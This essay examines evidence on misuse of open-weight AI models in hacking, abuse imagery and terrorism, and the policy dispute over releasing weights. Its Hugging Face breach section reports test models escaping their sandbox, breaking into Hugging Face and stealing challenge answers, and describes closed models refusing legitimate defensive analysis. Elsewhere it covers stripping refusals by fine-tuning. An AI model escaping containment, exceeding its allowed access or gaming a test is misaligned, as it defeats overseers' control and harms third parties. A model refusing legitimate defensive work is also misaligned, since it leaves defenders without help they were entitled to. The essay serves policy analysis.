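On 17 October 2026 CrowdStrike began to see attacks from a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group used DeepSeek and a free program for coordinating AI agents to target more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike says the group gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East. No government or victim has publicly confirmed this. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", which suggests that the group used DeepSeek through a hosted service but does not rule out that it ran the model privately.

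Earlier that month, one hacker broke into a logistics company and two insurance companies within five days. According to Johnson (2026), in *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go*, CrowdStrike assessed with moderate confidence that the hacker probably used a customised version of Z.AI's open-weight GLM. The agents worked in intense bursts, separated by short pauses in which the hacker corrected what had gone wrong, and the next attempt went better. In the third break-in, the hacker took passwords and other credentials within 74 minutes.

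Meyers worries more about a skilled person guiding agents than about someone who starts them and walks away. The other cases support him. The Zhuhai hacker's agent failed without supervision, and the operator in Taiwan lost targets by giving the agents too much freedom. If this pattern holds, open-weight models currently help people who can already hack more than they help beginners. Still, Meyers told Johnson that AI was mostly "just doing what we already know", and that organisations with good security could detect and stop such attacks.

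Russian state hackers used an open-weight model to supply some of a malicious program's instructions while it ran. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes the program, called LAMEHUG, to the Russia-linked group Fancy Bear. ThreatDown reports that the group used it against Ukrainian government targets in June 2025. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, running on a Hugging Face service.

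Fancy Bear had for many years been writing programs that collect documents, so the model was not essential. The model made LAMEHUG harder to recognise because the instructions could change each time. Hugging Face could have cut off LAMEHUG's access, but ThreatDown reports that newer programs run a model on the victim's computer. This requires open weights and a model small enough for an ordinary office machine.

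News reports sometimes attribute attacks to open models without evidence. TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* calls an attack on Taiwan's government "fully open source" in its headline, but notes that the investigators never identified the model. The harm is better established. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026 that compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.

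### How much open weights mattered

| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Did open weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's four groups | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Claude was hosted | Little, because Claude did most of the work |
| Zhuhai hacker | DeepSeek | Hosted by DeepSeek | Little, because DeepSeek could have stopped him |
| Operator in Taiwan | Modified open-weight models | Offline | Yes, after hosted models refused |
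| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and another model | Not established | Unclear |
| Logistics and insurance companies | Probably a customised GLM | Not established | Probably, though Claude might have served |
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5 | Hosted by Hugging Face | Somewhat, because Alibaba had no control |

Most of these attacks could probably have happened without open-weight models, given how readily closed ones helped other hackers. But this comparison understates the risk of open-weight models, because it depends on closed providers still failing to stop misuse. The attackers CrowdStrike observed almost always used older models. One group used both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI found about equally good at narrow hacking tasks. If Anthropic had blocked that group, DeepSeek V4 Pro would still have been a fairly good substitute.

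The harm that open-weight models add depends partly on how often closed models refuse to help. Suppose 100 hackers try a closed model first, and every hacker it refuses switches to an open-weight model that works half as well. If the closed model refuses ten of them, the open-weight model adds as much harm as five hackers using the closed model would, for a total equivalent to 95 hackers. If the closed model refuses 90, the open-weight model adds the equivalent of 45, for a total of 55. Better safeguards on closed models reduce the total harm in this example, but open-weight models account for much more of what remains.

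Some of these models were misused within months of their release. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out around April 2026, and the group that attacked Argentine healthcare was using it by August at the latest. LAMEHUG appeared about nine months after Qwen2.5. Mirai and EternalBlue did serious harm sooner, but they were finished attack programs, whereas a hacker still has to build a system around a model.

### What criminals buy

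Criminals can also pay for AI products that promise to answer anything. ThreatDown examined this market in June 2026 and found that most products were one of three things: a mainstream model with added instructions that weaken its safeguards, access to an ordinary model resold at a higher price, or a scam in which the seller takes the money and disappears. Models that criminals have trained themselves are extremely rare.

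The sellers advertise openly. WormGPT, one of the oldest brands, is now marketed as an "Ethical Hacking AI". ThreatDown found traces of services from Anthropic, xAI, Google Cloud, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, in the storefronts' code and internet records. A company can cut off a seller once it notices that the product uses its model, so much of this market is less independent than its advertising suggests.

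ThreatDown argues that criminals will prefer free offline models to a product like GhostGPT, which costs $50 a week. Fifty weeks of access costs $2,500, enough to buy the kind of graphics card that Epoch AI found could run a good small model. People still pay, perhaps because they don't know about the free models, don't want to set one up, or want a stronger model than their computer can run.

These products are weak evidence of harm from open weights. If a customer uses a resold closed model to write a phishing message, open weights played no part in it. If the seller never delivers a product, the customer may be the only victim.

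### Six thousand models without refusals

The supply of free models that don't refuse requests has grown quickly. Michigan Public reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by one popular method in 2024 and over 6,000 in 2026. ThreatDown searched for five labels, such as "uncensored", and found 6,644 models in July 2026. People had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. Publishers added 1,994 such models between April and June 2026, compared with 672 in the last three months of 2025.

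These counts depend heavily on the search terms. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, had already found 8,608 in September 2025 because he used a longer list that included words like "roleplay". Comparing his total with ThreatDown's would wrongly suggest that the supply had shrunk. Many entries may also be copies of the same model packaged for different computers. More than half of those in Sokhansanj's collection used a format designed for consumer hardware.

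Hugging Face counts downloads but doesn't publish how many people are behind them. Someone who rents a new server every day and downloads the model each time adds 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads a model once and offers it to thousands of customers adds only one. Sokhansanj found that the top 5 percent of publishers accounted for over 60 percent of downloads.

In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified models complied with 18.8 percent of unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. Models modified to remove refusals complied with 74.1 percent on average. A small modified model sometimes complied as often as one several times its size, but it was not necessarily as capable, because a model can comply with a request and still give a wrong or useless answer.

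People use these models for pornography and role-play, for security research, and to avoid refusals of innocent requests. Police can use them to simulate attacks. The number of downloads therefore does not show how many crimes result. If one in 10,000 of the 22 million monthly downloads led to a crime, there would be 2,200 crimes a month, and if one in ten million did, there would be about two. Growth in the number of models shows that anyone who wants to avoid refusals can do so, but estimating the number of crimes requires other evidence.

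### AI-generated abuse imagery

Sexual abuse imagery provides much stronger evidence of harm, but it comes from image generators, not language models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery online and works to have it removed, studied a dark web forum. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law.

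The forum's users favoured Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in August 2022. The IWF had confirmed its first AI-generated abuse images by June 2023, so the harm began within ten months of the release. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect more searching, but better video generators surely explain much of it.

Image generators were easy to run offline from the start because they are small. Sokhansanj notes that they usually have far fewer parameters than language models, which makes it more common for people to run them privately and remove their safeguards. The original Stable Diffusion has about a billion parameters, which take up about 2 GB at 16 bits each and fit on an ordinary gaming computer. Kimi K3's download is almost 800 times as large.

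Unlike the web, an image generator also lets offenders with no photo-editing skill make new images of a particular child from ordinary family pictures. This harms the child even if nobody ever touched them. Police may also spend time trying to rescue a child who does not exist.

Closed models have caused similar harm. In January 2026, users had xAI's Grok make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and xAI then restricted the feature. Nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers. Open weights probably mattered more here than in any of the hacking cases, since they gave offenders early access to a capable tool whose use no company could monitor.

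This record is weak evidence of how fast language models will cause harm, because making an illegal image completes the crime, whereas someone who gets advice from a language model still has to act on it. But the record shows that offenders will quickly adopt an open-weight model when it runs on cheap hardware and produces exactly what they want.

### Terrorism and weapons of mass destruction

There appears to be no public record of a biological or chemical attack in which the attacker used an open-weight model. This is consistent with the laboratory trials and the record of bomb plots, but it is weak evidence about the future, because the most capable open-weight models are only months old and such attacks were already rare before language models existed.

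The evidence on ordinary terrorism is anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a message in a chat room supporting Islamic State from someone who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The message doesn't show that the person used such a model, got a correct answer or intended to do anything. The best-documented bombing involving a language model took place outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the model was ChatGPT, which is not openly downloadable.

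Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Terrorists have used bombs, guns and knives far more often than viruses, which supports this view. But a company also has to consider how many people each kind of attack could kill, and a single epidemic could kill more people than many bombings.

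The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a model's willingness to help matters most, within the limits of what it can do. The article presents a test that compares closed and open-weight models on terrorist requests and describes the first results as poor. Willingness is a sensible measure for closed models. For open-weight models, it shows how the unmodified model behaves, which may be what an impulsive user encounters, but not someone who downloads a modified copy.

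### What investigators see and miss

Misuse of offline models is harder to find than misuse of closed ones. Suppose hackers carry out 100 operations with closed models and 100 with offline models. Investigators find exposed servers in 10 percent of each, and the providers of closed models detect 40 percent of the operations on their services. If the two kinds of discovery are independent, the public record will contain 46 operations with closed models and ten with offline ones. Closed models would appear to be misused almost five times as often, although the true numbers are equal.

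Exposed servers also give a skewed sample. CrowdStrike's four groups, Vapor Panda and the Zhuhai hacker all mistakenly left files exposed. In the Zhuhai case, the agent itself published the hacker's working folder, including his passwords for AI services and lists of targets, although he had been careful elsewhere and had deleted files after using them. Hackers who avoid this mistake are missing from the record, and they are probably more skilled and perhaps more likely to run models privately.

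Other biases make the problem look bigger than it is. Agents keep detailed records of their work, so an exposed server gives investigators much more to publish about an AI-assisted attack than about an ordinary one. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. ThreatDown, for instance, warns readers that they have six months to prepare. An investigator who finds a model on a hacker's server may also blame it for a break-in that the hacker carried out by hand. In the Zhuhai case, all the successful attacks were carried out by hand.

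Some types of harm are also easier to trace to AI than others. Anyone who finds an AI-generated abuse image may be able to tell that AI made it, even if the person who generated it was offline. A phishing message or a working exploit usually looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. This difference may partly explain why image generators have the clearest record of harm.

Police could narrow some of these gaps by recording which models they find on seized computers and comparing cases with and without them. This would reduce the dependence on companies that happen to find an open server, though it would not reveal how many offenders avoid arrest.

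### Predictions that events can test

In October 2026 the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard University, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper and several co-authors. The paper considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

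The predictions are about how the first attack would happen, so years without one would not refute them. If an attack happens, investigators will need to establish which model the attackers used, whether they ran it offline and what it did for them. Those facts are often missing even for recent hacking cases.

There may also be no single event that settles the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington research institute CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. To test that, researchers would need to track many small changes over several years, such as changes in how much propaganda terrorist groups produce and how many people it reaches.

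In July 2026, ThreatDown predicted that models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos would probably reach criminal markets within six months, by January 2027. To confirm the forecast, someone would have to test any model advertised as this capable, because sellers in this market often lie about what they have.

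## Defences after release and the dispute over releasing weights

After the operator in Taiwan switched to offline models, no AI provider could refuse the requests. But the operator still had to break into real networks, which their owners could have patched or monitored. A developer's safeguards are only one layer of defence. Other defences work before the weights are released, at the sites and companies that distribute or run them, or at the target.

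### Testing and staged release

Until the weights are public, a developer can still filter the training data, test how the finished model could be misused, and withhold it if the results are bad. The closest practice from the internet era is the waiting period that many researchers give a software maker before they publish a flaw, but nobody did anything similar with bomb manuals.

Few developers run tests designed for open weights. The RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing evaluation methods suit closed models and miss risks that open release creates. It proposes four standards and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

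The developers could not have aimed for standards that RAND had not yet published, and an untested model may be harmless. The result is therefore better evidence of how developers test their models than of how dangerous those models are. But it weakens any general claim that open releases add little risk, because most developers have not done the testing needed to support it.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It could have reversed every step except the last, so staging helps only if early users find the problem and the company is willing to stop before publishing the weights. If a developer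 discovers after publishing them that a model is too dangerous, Tse and colleagues can recommend only responses by the rest of society.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Most people download weights from a few large sites, such as Hugging Face, and most people who want to run the largest models have to rent chips from cloud companies. The sites can remove a model or ask downloaders to identify themselves, and the cloud companies can check their customers and close their accounts. Image matching is a comparable defence against harms of the open internet.

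A hosting site would need to recognise a banned model after someone has altered and renamed it. Researchers can sometimes trace a variant to its original model, or hide a watermark in the weights, but Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat both methods with some effort. Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

The number of models is part of the problem. Hugging Face hosted more than two million in 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). If an automatic test cost $3 per model, testing two million would cost $6 million, which a large company could afford. But such a test would miss abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, and tests that include fine-tuning cost far more.

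Many developers publish weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses. Tse and colleagues note that these terms often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Taking down a download page does not remove existing copies, as the printed-gun files showed. The largest models take longer to share secretly because of their size. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about a day and a half to download over a 100-megabit connection, whereas a version of Gemma 4 12B that runs on a laptop takes about nine minutes. Hosting sites and cloud companies therefore have more influence over the strongest models than over those that people can run at home.

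### What export controls can reach

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar letter to Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K3, because Moonshot does not control the copies.

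The Harvard Law Review notes that, even for closed models, lawyers have not settled whether a provider "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives an answer.

An earlier American rule, issued in January 2025 and soon abandoned by the Trump administration, covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each strong open release could therefore have freed some closed models from control. This made sense because there is little point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download a better one.

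Governments can still control weights before publication, and they can control chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. This may slow the training of future Chinese models, many of which would be open-weight. It does little to prevent misuse of existing models, because 16 chips rented by a criminal for an afternoon are unlikely to count as "significant" computing power. Smugglers also get around chip controls. Gomes cites a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

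Just Security published an argument that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse and would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are.

Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question in the United States, as restrictions on bomb manuals and gun files did. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

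### Rules on open weights in the United States, Europe and China

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models and gather evidence rather than restrict them. It observed that closed models' abilities were a good guide to what open-weight models might do later. It also recommended standard audits, which the government could make compulsory where appropriate.

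This approach depends on enough time between the warning and the release. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In 2026, AISI estimated the gap for hacking at 4 to 7 months. The two figures cover different tasks, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much, but 4 months is very little time to pass a law.

The US government now reviews some AI models before release under a voluntary programme, but the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). American officials have also threatened to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but had not done so by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). That dispute is mainly about whether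 Chinese companies copied American models, and blacklisting them for copying would not be aimed at misuse.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", whether open or closed. A model is presumed to have such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of these models should test them, try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

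Gomes points to a gap in these rules. Someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, but removing its refusals takes very little computing. Even the much longer attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which ran for 17 hours on two chips, used at most around 10^20 calculations, or about a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The people who make the most dangerous changes are also unlikely to file the required paperwork.

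In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models. An account linked to state television said foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but companies would face controls on transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. It also said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration process for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

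China's government had considered going further. In July, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options included barring public release (CNAS, 2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Cheung and Wang expect China to let companies release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive at home. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply but was not doing so. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks later.

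### Patching, screening and policing

Defences at the target work regardless of which model, if any, the attacker used. Patching is the main such defence against hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected security companies and researchers early access to strong closed models so they can find flaws before attackers have similar tools. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Linux developers disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July 2026, many of them probably found with AI.

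That is almost 150 flaws a day, whereas in 2017 many hospitals had not installed one important patch after 59 days. Because patches can also help attackers, faster discovery may leave organisations that are slow to install them worse off for a time, even as the software improves.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with sequences from dangerous organisms and investigate suspicious customers. Tse and colleagues list making this screening compulsory among the measures that make a society more resilient. Controls on bomb ingredients are the internet-era counterpart. Screening helps no matter how good the attacker's advice is, but it fails if some suppliers don't check their orders or the software misses a dangerous sequence.

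Control of materials has worked better for nuclear weapons than for explosives, because many ingredients of explosives have everyday uses.

Policing can remove repeat offenders, though often slowly. Uren describes Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers that became notorious in 2023 and that US prosecutors link to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransom payments. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two leading members to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. Such arrests can prevent a hacker's next crime, but they come too late for an attack that needs to succeed only once. Police did better against bomb plots because they often learned of them beforehand.

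Tse and colleagues argue that whether a release is acceptable depends partly on how well society can absorb the harm. By that standard, a release could be acceptable only in countries with good defences, but a developer cannot limit published weights to those countries.

### The case for openness

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning the US government against broad restrictions on open models, Lawfare reports. OpenAI signed a few days later. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the text of the letter, says open weights can strengthen competition and help reduce risk. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips needed to run them.

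Independent evidence for the benefits of releasing weights is strongest in research. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* examined more than 250 publications that needed access to weights. It identified eight broad uses of models, of which five were possible only with the weights and two mostly required them. Much of what researchers know about safeguards comes from research that needs access to weights, including the experiments on unlearning and data filtering.

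But many of those experiments used small models. A rule that restricted only the most capable releases would leave most such research unaffected, and developers could give vetted researchers access to the restricted models. Supporters of open release reply that some problems may appear only in the largest models, and that a company that chooses who studies its models might exclude its critics.

Gomes emphasises the concentration of power. A 2024 study he cites found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the chips used for AI. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Restricting releases would leave them dependent on a few foreign companies. Open weights reduce this dependence but do not end it. A country that relies on Chinese releases can keep the models it already has,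 but it still needs China to keep publishing new ones.

Open weights also let users run models privately on their own machines and let defenders work without a provider's permission. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune that attackers already ignore guardrails and that defenders need the same abilities. His business depends on open models, but the strength of his argument depends on whether defenders make better use of the models than attackers do, which nobody has measured.

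### The case for restriction

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that a powerful model is safe before publishing its weights, because there is no way to undo a release. This requirement reverses the burden of proof in the marginal-risk procedure. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warn that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake.

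MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea". He wants the government to test both open and closed models and ban those that fail. One objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this with ten training examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents.

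This reply is weak, because OpenAI can inspect the examples customers upload and revoke their access. A better answer is to test what the model can do after its refusals are removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and those results remain relevant after release.

Another objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the journalist Tony Peng, is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that gun laws have worked in many countries. He adds that users need hosting sites and cloud companies, which American law can reach.

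However, once police seize a gun, its owner no longer has it. Abuse imagery, which MacCarthy also mentions, is a closer comparison, and it has kept circulating for decades although it is illegal. A ban would still make a dangerous model harder for careless or impulsive people to find. It would hinder organised criminals less, and it would deprive nearly all legitimate users of the model.

Gomes argues that restrictions could make misuse harder to see by pushing people towards smuggled chips, foreign services and unofficial copies. He prefers safeguards built into the chips, which could check what large computers are doing. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large scale, and it would not cover chips people already own.

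Another argument for holding models back is that the time to prepare for attacks is shrinking. Uren expects that open-weight models will soon be capable of attacks like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026. He still opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, because they are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have already proved useful for defence.

### The Hugging Face breach

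Both sides cite that attack. OpenAI was using a set of challenges called ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of several closed models with reduced refusals. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) says the models found a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied programs to the test environment and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the challenges, broke in and took them.

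The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Most of the models' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were to blame until 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen passwords, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

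Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the commercial models that refused much of the work of analysing the attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to finish in hours a job that it says would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the alert to a separate AI-assisted alarm system and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis that followed, although some reports credited GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack.

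The breach shows that a company can keep its weights private and still fail to contain its models or notice what they are doing, and that refusals can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. It wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

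Hugging Face's interpretation is more convincing. The closed models' refusals were a problem partly because nobody had vetted Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. If OpenAI had done this before July, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2, although it would have had to send stolen passwords and other sensitive data to another company.

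The breach is also not evidence that closed models are more dangerous than open-weight ones. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. An equally capable open-weight model with its refusals removed might carry out such an attack for someone who requested it. OpenAI afterwards shut down the unreleased model that had done most of the damage, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it, but a developer cannot withdraw published weights that others have already downloaded.

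Researchers would need to compare many break-ins to find out whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. These would have to include some where the defender had only closed models and some where the attacker used an open-weight one.

### When only one country restricts releases

Restricting the release of weights in one country changes little if comparable weights are available from another. The effect depends on which country is ahead. In a hypothetical example, developers in country A could publish weights with a dangerous ability in January, those in country B in April, and those in country C in October. A restriction in country A alone would delay the ability's release until April, while restrictions only in B or C would not delay it.

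| Who restricts release | When the ability becomes downloadable | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | None |
| Only B | January | None |
| Only A | April | 3 months |
| A and B | October | 9 months |

If the ability leads to four extra successful attacks a month, A acting alone prevents 12, B acting alone prevents none, and the two acting together prevent 36. This supports MacCarthy's call for the United States and China to cooperate on a few narrow dangers while they compete over everything else.

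In general ability, the United States is currently closer to country B, because the strongest open-weight model is Chinese. If the United States alone banned the release of its best weights, attackers could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro. Just Security published a similar warning that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China but would lead more of the world to adopt Chinese models. A Chinese restriction would matter more, though Amazon's Ergo is not far behind in ability.

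The order can differ by subject. In Reflection's comparison, the American model Beam scored highest on questions about human pathogens, so withholding it could have made a small difference there, even though Kimi K3 was stronger in other areas of biology. A restriction in country A also slows country B if B's developers learn from A's published weights, and the delay is then longer than the table suggests.

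A short delay can still be worthwhile if defenders are close to finishing their work. Three extra months would help a hospital that needs two more months to replace its vulnerable equipment, but would do little for one that has not started.
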